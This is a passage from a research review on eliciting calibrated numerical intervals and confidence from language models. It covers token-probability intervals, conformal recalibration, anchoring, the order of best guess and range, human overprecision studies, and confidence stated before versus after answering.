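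Asking for 50% intervals would separate the two explanations, because the tunnel account predicts 32.5% coverage and the simpler account still predicts 62%. In similar data on people, two of Alpert and Raiffa's groups had 33% coverage with 50% ranges and 61% with 98% ranges before training. Dividing by the requested levels gives b = 0.66 and 0.62, close to the single value the tunnel account needs. But in another experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, coverage at the same levels was 23% and 61%, which gives b = 0.46 and 0.62, so the formula doesn't describe people in general.

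The shortfall in the forecasting test grows with the requested level, which also fits the tunnel theory, because the formula makes the shortfall (1 − b) times that level. However, b would have to be about 0.45 for Claude Opus 4.5 on survey statistics and 0.7 to 0.8 on forecasts. These values are consistent with the theory, which allows b to differ between questions, but they could not have been predicted from it.

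Epstein and colleagues also suggest that a model's written reasoning narrows its view. One of their questions asks how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. In one run, a model might start by assuming ten ants per square metre, and in another a thousand. Each assumption then acts as a self-generated anchor, and the model gives a narrow range around whatever follows from it. They propose to measure this with entropy, H, which is larger when probability is more spread out:

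tunnel index = H(answer | question) − average H(answer | question, reasoning)

They report no measurements of this index. In any case, written reasoning can't be the only cause of overprecision, because Hobor and colleagues found a similar degree of it in their two controls.

### Intervals from token probabilities

A model's token probabilities give a distribution over answers, so the model doesn't have to be asked for a range. Epstein and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reply with only a whole number, then took the 20 most likely first tokens and rescaled the probabilities of the integers among them to sum to 1. For a 90% interval, they add the probabilities of the integers, starting with the most likely, until the total passes 90%. Suppose the model gives the exponent 11 a probability of 50%, 12 25%, 10 12% and 9 5%. Passing 90% takes all four, so the interval runs from 9 to 12.

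The next table compares these intervals with the ones GPT-4o-mini wrote itself. The last column shows the written intervals after recalibration, a method explained later.

| Level | Coverage, written | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written | Score, token probabilities | Score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.92 | 33.32 | 20.78 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.58 | 52.70 | 42.68 |
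| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.57 | 191.03 | 108.98 |

Using token probabilities raised coverage by 22 to 30 percentage points. But the interval score got worse at the 90% level, so the penalty for the extra width or the remaining misses must have outweighed the benefit of the extra hits. At the 99% level, coverage reached only 90%. One possible reason is that the method drops values outside the top 20 tokens and rescales the rest, while a 99% interval depends on those unlikely values.

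Calculating a number's probability takes more care when the number spans several tokens. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) calculates the probability of "23" by multiplying the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after "2". It counts "2" alone as an answer only if the reply ends there. It also excludes cases where the valid answers among the top five tokens have a total probability below 0.90, rather than filling in the missing probability.

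Epstein and colleagues describe flattening an overly peaked distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2, probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% become about 59%, 26% and 15%. Choosing T requires questions with known answers, and the method's main convenience is that it otherwise needs none. The method also needs an interface that reveals enough token probabilities, and of the three companies they tested, only OpenAI had one. The reply must begin with the number, so the model can't write out its reasoning first.

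*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a probe, a small predictor that reads the model's internal state. Before the model writes any token, the probe predicts the number the model is about to give and properties of its predictive distribution. The probe worked well on time series, but using it requires access to the model's internal state.

### Pooling repeated calls

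If the perception tunnel exists, asking the same question many times should reveal the full distribution, because each call uses a different slice of it. Epstein and colleagues prove that the right way to combine the replies is to take a low quantile of the lower bounds and a high quantile of the upper bounds. For a 90% interval, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles.

With b = 0.65, the slice can start anywhere from percentile 0 to percentile 35. The lower bounds are 3.25 points higher, so they are spread evenly from 3.25 to 38.25. The 5% quantile of these is

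3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5

which is exactly where the lower bound of an honest 90% interval belongs. The same calculation works for any b, so nobody has to estimate it. Averaging the bounds would not have this effect. The average lower bound is at 20.75 and the average upper bound at 79.25, so the interval would still have only about 58.5% coverage.

Epstein and colleagues did not test pooling. Pooling requires at least dozens of calls for a 90% interval and hundreds for a 99% interval, because twenty replies are too few to estimate a 0.5% quantile. The replies must also vary a great deal. In the pricing scenario described earlier, some models gave nearly the same estimate on every call. If a model does the same with ranges, pooling returns that range.

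### Fixing the width and asking for the probability

An experimenter can also fix the width of the range and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with LifeEval, a test in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They told eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked each model to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. They used American life tables to find the correct probability for each guess.

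For a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, while the correct figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average was too low, at 80.5% when the correct figure was 92.0%. Over all margins, the five reasoning models were close to correct, stating 53.5% on average when the figure from the life tables was 54.2%. The other six models stated 66.5% when the correct figure was 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence as the questions got harder.

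The reasoning models' good result may be partly due to the subject, because life tables are widely published and a model can calculate from them. However, there is a human precedent in a 1975 experiment described in the review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. When people gave values for stated probabilities, 34% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. When others judged the probability of supplied values, such as the probability that Canada's population was above 25 million, only 5% fell outside. Supplying values to a language model carries a risk, since each one could act as an anchor.

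*LEAP* (2026), a forecasting method, has the model give only a central estimate from each piece of evidence. A fixed table then sets the uncertainty according to recorded features of the evidence. This makes the interval widths easy to check, but their quality depends on the table.

Training can also improve interval widths. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a model based on its whole set of sampled predictions. After this training, the spread of the samples matched the size of the errors better than after standard fine-tuning or training with a squared-error reward. The paper's coverage results still include a statistical adjustment of the spread after training, so training did not replace recalibration.

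### Conformal recalibration

Conformal recalibration learns from past misses how much wider the intervals should be. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, one first puts n calibration questions with known answers to the model and computes a score for each:

score = |true value − estimate| / width of the model's interval

After sorting the scores from smallest to largest, one takes the score in position k as the multiplier q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up to a whole number. Each new interval then becomes

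estimate ± q × width

If the model's estimate is 30, its interval runs from 25 to 35 and the multiplier q is 1.8, the new interval is 30 ± 18, or 12 to 48. That is 3.6 times as wide as the original, because the formula extends the interval by q times the full original width on each side of the estimate. A multiplier of 0.5 would leave the width unchanged. Hobor and colleagues report typical multipliers of 2 to 5 and say that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide.

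Epstein and colleagues instead extend both ends of every interval by the same amount. Their score is the distance from the true value to the nearest bound, made negative if the value lies inside the interval, so the method can also narrow intervals that are too wide. Addition suits FermiEval because its prompt allows L and U to be equal, and no multiplier can widen an interval whose width is zero. Multiplication makes more sense for questions in different units, and it keeps the model's own distinction between easy and hard questions.

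Both versions brought coverage close to the requested level in most cases. In FermiEval, recalibration also lowered the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level, so the improvement in coverage outweighed the score's penalty for wider intervals. An interval ten times as wide may still be too vague for a decision, but it reflects what the model knows more accurately than the original did.

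*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that the new interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, provided that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is because the new score is equally likely to have any rank among n + 1 exchangeable scores, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate and its original intervals are poor.

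This method needs at least 19 calibration questions for 95% intervals and at least 99 for 99% intervals, because with fewer questions k exceeds n. Hobor and colleagues recommend a minimum of 15, but for a 95% interval k would then be 16, and there is no sixteenth score. They calibrated on 30% of the answered questions in each group of 100, or at most about 30. With 30 questions, k is also 30 for a 95% interval, so the worst miss sets the multiplier for every new interval. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which recalibrates the scores that models give when grading text, found that average coverage rose to 90% and varied less as the calibration set grew.

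The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, coverage of 99% on the easy ones and 91% on the hard ones satisfies a 95% guarantee. The forecasting results suggest that very large quantities would be among the hard ones, so they may need their own calibration set.

### When the guarantee fails

In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues raised objections to recalibrating human experts. One was that an expert who suspects that someone is adjusting the answers may start to compensate. This is not a problem with a fixed model in separate calls, because adjusting its earlier answers doesn't affect later ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues also warned that the real questions must match the calibration questions in difficulty, which is close to what exchangeability requires.

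Their third objection was that adjusted probabilities may no longer obey the rules of probability. Widened intervals can have the same problem. Suppose a model estimates 30 in two calls, one asking for a 90% interval and the other for a 95% interval. The 90% interval extends 10 on each side of the estimate, but through random variation the 95% interval extends only 8. If the multipliers are 1.8 and 2.0, the new 90% interval is 12 to 48 and the new 95% interval is 14 to 46, although the 95% interval should be at least as wide as the 90% interval.

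Forecasts may not meet the exchangeability condition because the calibration questions come from the past. If some of their answers were in the model's training data, its errors on them will be too small, and so will the multiplier. The same happens if the calibration questions cover a calm period and the forecasts cover a crisis. A new model version or a new prompt also needs a new calibration set.

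An anchor can break the guarantee even if nothing else changes. Suppose the calibration prompts contained no outside numbers and gave the multiplier of 1.8. The true value is 30, and without an anchor the model would estimate 30 with a width of 10. The new prompt opens with a question about whether the quantity is above 80, and the estimate moves 40% of the way to 80, landing at 50. If the width stays at 10, the recalibrated interval runs from 32 to 68 and misses the true value. The anchor has raised the score from 0 to 20/10 = 2, which exceeds the multiplier of 1.8.

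Putting similar anchors into the calibration prompts would restore the guarantee, since the scores would then include the shifts that anchors cause. However, this requires a larger multiplier, which widens every interval on both sides even though a high anchor pulls only upward. If the anchor serves no purpose, removing it from the prompt avoids this widening. Otherwise, the calibration questions need anchors of the same kind, at similar distances from the truth and in the same mix of high and low.

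## Best guess first or range first

A forecaster who gives both a best guess and a range usually starts with the guess. The guess may act as a self-generated anchor that keeps both bounds too close to it. If so, asking for the range first should produce wider ranges and better coverage.

A simple formula shows how much damage such an anchor could do. Let L and U be the bounds that someone would give without writing a guess, g the written guess, and a the share of the distance by which it draws each bound in:

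lower bound = L + a × (g − L)

upper bound = U − a × (U − g)

With bounds of 800 and 1,600, a guess of 1,200 and a pull of 0.4, the range shrinks to 960 to 1,440. If the original range had a 90% chance of containing the truth and the errors are normally distributed, the new one has about a 68% chance. A pull of ordinary strength could therefore explain much of why models' 90% intervals contained the truth only 62% to 79% of the time in forecasts.

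But models also give narrow ranges when nobody asks for a guess. Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini only for a lower and an upper bound, and just 63% of its 90% intervals contained the true value. The model may settle on a central value without writing it, or the narrowness may have another cause. Psychologists have faced the same question about people's ranges.

### Written guesses and people's ranges

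Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that anchoring explains at least part of people's overprecision. Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, illustrate how this might work by quoting an imagined train of thought. A person who wants a 98% range for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968 starts from the population, works through the number of cars, how long they last and the foreign share of the market, and arrives at 900,000. The person then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to get a range of about 600,000 to 1,200,000, which hardly allows for mistakes in the earlier steps.

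Tversky and Kahneman's own evidence came from comparing two procedures. One group set lower and upper bounds so that the true value had a 10% chance of falling below the range and a 10% chance of falling above it. By Block and Harper's calculation, these 80% ranges contained the truth 52% of the time. Another group saw the first group's median bounds and judged the odds that each was above the true value. This group was too cautious. Their odds implied a 32% chance that the truth lay within ranges that would have contained it 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people setting bounds start from a best guess, while people judging odds start from fifty-fifty.

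Block and Harper tested this account by having some people write a best guess before their range, while others gave only a range. Writing the guess first improved the ranges. If the account were right, it should have made no difference, because everyone starts from a guess anyway, or made the ranges worse by strengthening the anchor. The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true value for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore.

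| Experiment | People per group | Stated level | Range only | Own guess written first | Another person's guess shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 34.6% | 46.1% | – |
| 3 | 23 | 50% | – | 41.7% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 20 | 50% | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5 | 40 | 90% | 34.5% | 43.8% | – |
| 6 | 25 | 90% | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |
| 6, with a rating of one's own ability | 25 | 90% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 35.2% |

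On familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, people were not reliably overconfident with or without a guess.

The numbers from other people acted as anchors. The middle of a participant's range correlated with the guess on the sheet at about 0.4 in the 50% experiments and 0.53 in the sixth, compared with roughly zero for numbers the participant had not seen. But across the experiments, people who saw a guess did not give reliably narrower ranges than people who saw none (p = .16), and their ranges contained the truth about as often.

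In the fifth experiment, a further 40 people settled on a guess without writing it down. Their ranges contained the truth 35.0% of the time, almost the same as for people who had no such instruction. This fits the idea that people form a guess anyway, but it means the improvement came from writing the guess down. Block and Harper suggest that writing a definite number makes people notice how little they know. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity at an average of 3.5 after writing their own guess, 4.3 without a guess and 5.1 after reading someone else's.

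The gain from writing a guess first was modest. In the fifth experiment, the upper bound averaged 5.6 times the lower bound after a written guess and 3.9 times without one. Each bound was therefore a factor of 2.4 or 2.0 from the middle of the range, while the middles were off by a factor of about five. Warning people not to be overconfident had a similar effect in the first experiment, raising the hit rate from 28.7% to 38.3%. The stated confidence level made little difference, as people's 90% ranges contained the truth no more often than other people's 50% ranges. GPT-4o-mini's coverage also changed little with the stated level.

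These experiments compare writing a guess before the range with writing no guess. No group wrote the guess after the range, so the experiments don't show which order is better. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues) also describes the evidence as mixed, because a 2008 study by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg found that people gave narrower ranges after making an estimate first. One suggested explanation is that experts and novices react differently.

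A range written first may also act as an anchor and pull the best guess towards itself. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments that compared questions about a single value, such as a computer price of $1,000, with questions about a range, such as $800 to $1,200. The ranges shifted later judgements about as much as the single values did.

### Separate bounds, chosen confidence and bins

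Soll and Klayman found that people were more overconfident when asked for one 80% interval than when asked for the two bounds separately, according to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020). The two requests are mathematically the same. If the truth has a 90% chance of being above the lower bound and a 90% chance of being below the upper bound, 10% is left on each side, which makes an 80% interval. Soll and Klayman's explanation is that each new question makes people draw on more of what they know. The anchoring account could also explain the result, if people asked for a single range start from its middle and people asked for one bound don't.

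Soll and Klayman (2004) found that ordinary intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the truth 39% of the time. Most of the overconfidence came from ranges that were systematically too narrow. Some also came from inconsistent widths, since ranges that are too wide on some questions and too narrow on others miss more often overall.

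In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested two procedures that ask for the range before the best guess. In the three-point procedure, an expert gives a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess for an assigned confidence level. The four-step procedure also asks how confident the expert is that the interval contains the truth. The participants were 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health experts, who predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists, who predicted populations of marine invertebrates.

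Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the truth 68.1% of the time, much better than in earlier research. This is weak evidence for putting the range first, because the earlier research used different people and questions. In the two studies that compared the procedures, the four-step one reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the other (95% interval 0.04 to 1.18). Both procedures put the range first, so the order can't explain this difference. A more likely explanation is the confidence question, which has experts judge a range they have already given instead of producing one to match a prescribed confidence level.

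Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, did away with the bounds altogether. They divided the whole range of possible answers into bins, and participants gave the probability that each bin contained the truth. For the number of fjords in Norway, someone might answer as follows:

| Bin | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 10% |
| 500 to 1,000 | 25% |
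| 1,000 to 1,500 | 35% |
| 1,500 to 2,000 | 20% |
| 2,000 to 2,500 | 10% |

If the probability is spread evenly within each bin, 5% lies below 250 and 5% above 2,250, so the 90% interval runs from 250 to 2,250. In three experiments, this method significantly reduced overprecision, regardless of how wide the bins or the whole scale were. Haran's dissertation reports that it sometimes eliminated the bias. People who had filled in the bins also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals. This suggests that they had been overlooking values far from their first idea, and that the improvement didn't come only from the arithmetic.

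### Anchors and whole distributions

An outside anchor can change the width and shape of a belief as well as its centre. *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions* (Holm, Samahita and colleagues, 2024) asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a double room in a central four-star hotel in Rome on one night in February 2023. The anchored groups first said whether the average price was above or below an anchor, which was either the lowest real price ($134) or the highest ($546). Some people then estimated the average, while others drew a histogram of the prices in 16 bins from $0 to $799. A control group drew the histogram without an anchor. More accurate answers earned more money, up to $5.

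| | After the low anchor | After the high anchor | Difference | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, stated directly | $292 | $481 | $189 | 0.53 |
| Average price, from the histogram | $339 | $418 | $80 | 0.16 |

Asking for a distribution thus removed more than half of the anchor's effect on the average. The anchors also narrowed the histograms, whose standard deviation averaged $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low one and $134 after the high one. The weight within the histograms also shifted towards the anchor. They had a longer tail of high prices without an anchor but were almost symmetrical after the high one.

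The narrowing isn't quite the same as overprecision. A histogram of hotel prices shows how much a participant thinks prices vary between hotels, not how certain the participant is, and someone can be sure that prices vary widely. To measure the effect on overprecision, an experimenter would have to ask for a distribution over one unknown number, such as the average price.

The bins may also explain some of the smaller effect. Holm and colleagues note that people tend to give an outcome more probability when it is divided into parts, which moves answers towards an even spread over the bins. If every participant had spread 58% of the probability evenly and used the rest for the belief they would otherwise have stated, the difference would have fallen from $189 to $80. But each histogram would then have had a standard deviation of at least $175, well above the observed averages, so an even spread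 on that scale can't be the whole explanation. Holm and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect because drawing a distribution takes more thought, and because a single number is more like a stated average than a histogram.

The benefit doesn't carry over reliably to language models. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced anchoring in Qwen3-8B but raised it in gpt-oss-120b.

### Why a model's two orders can disagree

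Let x₁ be a prompt that asks for the guess before the range, and x₂ one that asks for the range before the guess. The probability that the model gives a guess g with bounds l and u is then

guess first: P(g | x₁) × P(l, u | x₁, g)

range first: P(l, u | x₂) × P(g | x₂, l, u)

The two products would be equal if the model had one joint distribution over the three numbers and both prompts drew from it. Adding up over all possible guesses gives a condition that an experimenter can check:

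sum over g of P(g | x₁) × P(l, u | x₁, g) = P(l, u | x₂)

Each range should turn up equally often whether the model writes its guess or its range first. Suppose that when a model writes its guess first, it answers 1,000 fjords in 60% of its replies and 1,400 in the other 40%. It adds the wide range 500 to 2,500 after 20% of the lower guesses and 30% of the higher ones. The wide range then appears in 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 24% of its replies. If the same model gives that range in 55% of its replies when it writes the range first, the condition fails, and writing the guess first has made its ranges narrower. Training doesn't enforce the condition, because the two prompts are different texts.

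The range can also affect the guess. A model that has just written "100 to 10,000" might guess the midpoint, 5,050, or the geometric mean, 1,000. People in Block and Harper's experiments wrote guesses close to the geometric mean. A model that used the midpoint would guess far too high on quantities whose plausible values span several orders of magnitude.

A reasoning model may work out a central value before it starts its answer. It might then hardly matter whether the answer gives the best guess or the range first. Similarly, people told to keep a guess in mind gave the same ranges as people given no such instruction. Unlike those people, though, the model has already written its guess in its reasoning, where it can influence both the range and the final guess.

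### Distributions, quantiles and means

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, compared several ways of asking models for a whole distribution. Their benchmark has 178 statistics (43 on the labour market, 61 on company finance and 74 on health). They computed most of these by filtering large datasets on randomly chosen conditions. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a given range. A model is unlikely to have seen such a figure in training, but it can estimate it from related facts.

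The models answered with priors, probability distributions that an analyst could later update with data. They chose a normal distribution, a lognormal one for quantities with a long upper tail, or a beta distribution for proportions. Renda and colleagues then compared the priors with estimates from small random samples of the same data, such as five patients or five job postings. Overall, the priors were about as accurate as estimates from five data points, but this varied by subject. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini came closer to the truth than estimates from five data points on 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the finance ones and 37% of the labour market ones.

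Even poor priors were useful when combined with data. In all three subjects, combining o4-mini's priors with five samples gave a better result than combining an uninformative prior with the same samples about 70% of the time.

The models' stated spreads were often wrong. On company finance, a range had to extend about three standard deviations on each side of the best models' means to include 80% of the true values. For a well-calibrated normal distribution, 1.28 is enough, so the stated standard deviations were less than half as large as they should have been. In all three subjects, the models also tended to estimate too high.

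Renda and colleagues tested whether the way of asking mattered by giving o4-mini and GPT-4o three different prompts. One asked directly for the parameters of the distribution. Another asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, in that order. The third asked for a mean and then a standard deviation. The choice of prompt did not meaningfully affect accuracy or calibration.

This comparison is relevant to the order of guess and range because one prompt asks for the mean before the spread, while the other asks for the 5th percentile before the median. If writing down a best guess strongly narrowed a model's uncertainty, the prompt that started with the mean should have produced clearly narrower distributions. But all the prompts asked for an explanation before the final figures, and the percentile prompt asked for the estimates in that explanation. The models may therefore have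 arrived at the numbers in a different order from the one in their final lines.

The prompts also contained sample answers with different spreads. For a proportion, the sample in the percentile prompt had a 90% range 0.25 wide, while the sample in the other prompt had a standard deviation of 0.05, or a 90% range about 0.16 wide. If a model copied these spreads, the results could show an order effect where there was none, or mask a real one.

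### A point estimate before five candidates

A pilot experiment by Jhang seemed to show that a model estimates probabilities more accurately when it writes a point estimate first. The task used short stories in which Bayes' rule determines the correct probability. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave a single answer and 19.3 when it gave five estimates in any order. The error fell to 7.3 points when it wrote a point estimate and then five estimates in ascending order, and to 6.3 when the five were in descending order. Qwen3-8B's error was 29.9 points with a single answer, 18.3 with five unordered estimates and 14.8 with a point estimate followed by an ascending list.

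A self-generated anchor could produce such a gain. If the first guess is good, later estimates that stay close to it will be better than those that move far from it. But each of these averages covers only four problems, and the successful format added a point estimate and put the list in order at the same time.

Later tests did not confirm the pilot's result. With eight problems on each of five response scales, GPT-4o-mini's error was 19.3 points when a point estimate was combined with an ascending list, compared with 21.1 for an unordered list and 15.7 for a single answer. Jhang then ran a preregistered test that separated the point estimate from the ordering, using four models that included Qwen3-8B but not GPT-4o-mini. Writing the point estimate first changed the average error by −0.17 points, with an interval from −1.63 to +1.36. This nearly rules out an average improvement of 1.5 points,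 the smallest Jhang had counted as meaningful. These tests measured the accuracy of a single final number, so they don't show whether the first estimate narrows the spread of the ones that follow.

### An experiment on order

None of these experiments changed only the order of a guess and a range in a model's reply. A direct test would put the same questions to the same model in several ways:

| Condition | What the text contains when the model writes its range |
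|---|---|
| Separate calls | The question |
| Joint call, range first | The question and a request for a guess afterwards |
| Joint call, guess first | The question and the model's own guess |
| Joint call, altered guess | The question and a guess that the experimenter has raised or lowered |
| Another forecaster's guess | The question and the same number from a different source |

The main comparison is between the two orders in a joint call, where the model gives both a guess and a range. If the guess acts as an anchor, putting it first should narrow the ranges and lower their coverage, but Block and Harper's findings suggest the opposite. In separate calls, the model gives a range without writing a guess. Comparing those ranges with the range-first replies would show whether asking for a guess changes the range even before the model writes one.

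Raising or lowering the model's guess by 20% would show how much the bounds move with it. A range that shifts with the altered guess but keeps its width would resemble the ranges of people who saw someone else's number. Attributing the same number to another forecaster would then test whether the source affects the model's range, as it did people's.

The experiment should use questions that the model can't answer from memory, such as the filtered statistics in *OpenEstimate*. Each model should run with reasoning off and on. When it is on, the experimenter should record whether a central value appears in the reasoning before the range.

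The experimenter has to judge coverage and width together, using the interval score, because either question order could improve one and worsen the other. Suppose the ranges from the start of this section, 800 to 1,600 and 960 to 1,440, are 90% intervals. If the truth is 1,300, both contain it, and the narrower one has the better (lower) score, 480 against 800. If the truth is 1,500, the wider one still scores 800, while the narrower one misses by 60 and scores 480 + 20 × 60 = 1,680. For quantities in different units, the experimenter can compute the scores on logarithms of the bounds and the truth.

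Testing both orders on the same questions would require far fewer questions. Suppose coverage is about 70% and the order changes it by 5 percentage points. With 400 different questions for each order, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, too large for a clear result. If both orders use the same 400 questions and only one in ten switches between a hit and a miss, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points. Repeating each question several times in each order would also show how much of the switching is variation between runs.

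## Confidence before and after the answer

A model's stated confidence, the probability it gives that its answer is correct, also depends on whether it comes before or after the answer. A user can ask for it first ("How likely are you to solve this?") or last ("How likely is your answer to be right?"). Stated confidence is usually a little more accurate after the answer. But a model that has written an answer also tends to be overconfident in it, and can become underconfident if the user then disagrees.

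### Two different probabilities

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to state both probabilities, which they define as

before answering: P(c = 1 | x)

after answering: P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

Here x is the prompt, z is the model's written reasoning, ŷ is its answer, and c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The first probability is the share of all attempts at the problem that would succeed. The second is the probability that the attempt the model has just made is correct.

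A model's confidence before and after answering may properly differ, because the attempt provides evidence. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly in 60% of its attempts. Six attempts in ten produce a tidy result, which is right 90% of the time, and the other four produce a messy one, which is right 15% of the time. The model should report 60% confidence before the attempt, then 90% after a tidy result or 15% after a messy one.

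The average of the later figures is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, the same as the earlier one. The two must match for any coherent forecaster, so an experimenter can check this without knowing the right answer. If a model gives 60% before solving an equation and its later figures average 85% over many attempts, at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

A coherent forecaster also gains accuracy by waiting:

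expected Brier score before − expected Brier score after = variance of the later confidence

In the example, the expected score falls from 0.24 to 0.105. If a model's confidence becomes less accurate after it answers, the answer must have distorted its judgement.

Finlay and colleagues had the model attempt each training problem several times. They rewarded its confidence before answering for matching the share of attempts that succeeded, and its confidence after answering for matching the result of that attempt. They measured the results partly by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the share that were correct. On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter model's error was 52.5% lower than with the best method that asked for confidence only once.

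They also suggest using the difference between the two figures to see how thinking changed the model's uncertainty. But the model writes both figures in one reply, so the first may anchor the second and make the difference too small.

### Does waiting for the answer help?

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared the confidence of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models before and after they answered. Kale used 1,800 questions each on factual recall, logic and mathematics, chosen so that right and wrong answers each made up at most 65% of the total.

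Besides calibration error, Kale reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. The two measures can disagree, since a model that is right half the time and always assigns 50% confidence has no calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5.

Confidence given after the answer was usually better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong answers, mostly by modest amounts. The largest gain was in mathematics, where the two closed models' AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and their calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21. The open models' AUROC in mathematics rose only from 0.59 to 0.62. The exception was logic, where the closed models separated right from wrong answers better before answering, with an AUROC of 0.73.

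An earlier experiment seems to favour asking a model for its confidence without having it answer in the same call. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high school, college and expert level. The model estimated in one call how many of the ten it could answer correctly, and answered them by letter in another. Xu and colleagues compared this with several other methods, including asking for each answer with its confidence, and asking for all ten answers followed by an estimate of how many were right.

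The table gives the calibration error in percentage points, averaged over the three expert subjects and over high school and college biology, where the models got roughly 90% right.

| Model and questions | Each answer with its confidence | Ten answers, then a count | Count without answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, expert | 42.5 | 38.6 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert | 49.1 | 50.2 | 16.1 |
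| GPT-4o, expert | 37.3 | 28.1 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-70B, biology | 1.8 | 7.0 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, biology | 3.3 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o, biology | 3.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Leaving out the answers made the models less confident. This helped on expert questions, where they had been far too confident, but made Llama and Claude worse on easy ones. Xu and colleagues report that the method cut GPT-4o's average error by 58.4% compared with asking for each answer and its confidence. But their table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. Averaging GPT-4o's nine individual results gives a cut of 43%, from 23.2 to 13.2 points.

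These results are compatible with Kale's. A mathematical solution takes several steps, and the model can notice a problem in them when it judges its answer. A letter chosen without any working gives the model hardly any evidence beyond the question itself, but answering still makes it overconfident. The models in the earlier experiment were also about two years older. A single count for ten questions can't show which of the ten answers is wrong, so the method can't replace confidence in a particular answer.

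### Agents that work for many steps

Evidence from AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, is mixed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

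Li and colleagues attribute this largely to changes of direction. On one of the three test sets, 87% of the runs contained at least one change, and the average was 8.5 changes. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, although the fourth led to the right man. The early figures reflected searches that the agent soon gave up. A good forecast of the whole attempt would have allowed for such changes.

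*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite tendency in programming. The study used three models on 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before any attempt or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | AUROC before | AUROC after |
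|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With only 100 tasks, none of the three differences between the estimates before and after the attempt is statistically reliable, though all go in the same direction. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code anchors the reviewer and distracts it from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the model would have to guess the exact name of a browser setting. The code failed, but the reviewer had estimated an 82% chance of success after reading it.

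The two kinds of agent probably differ in how well they could check the result. A research agent can finish by opening a page that confirms its answer. The code reviewers could read the files but not run any tests, so a wrong solution could look much like a right one.

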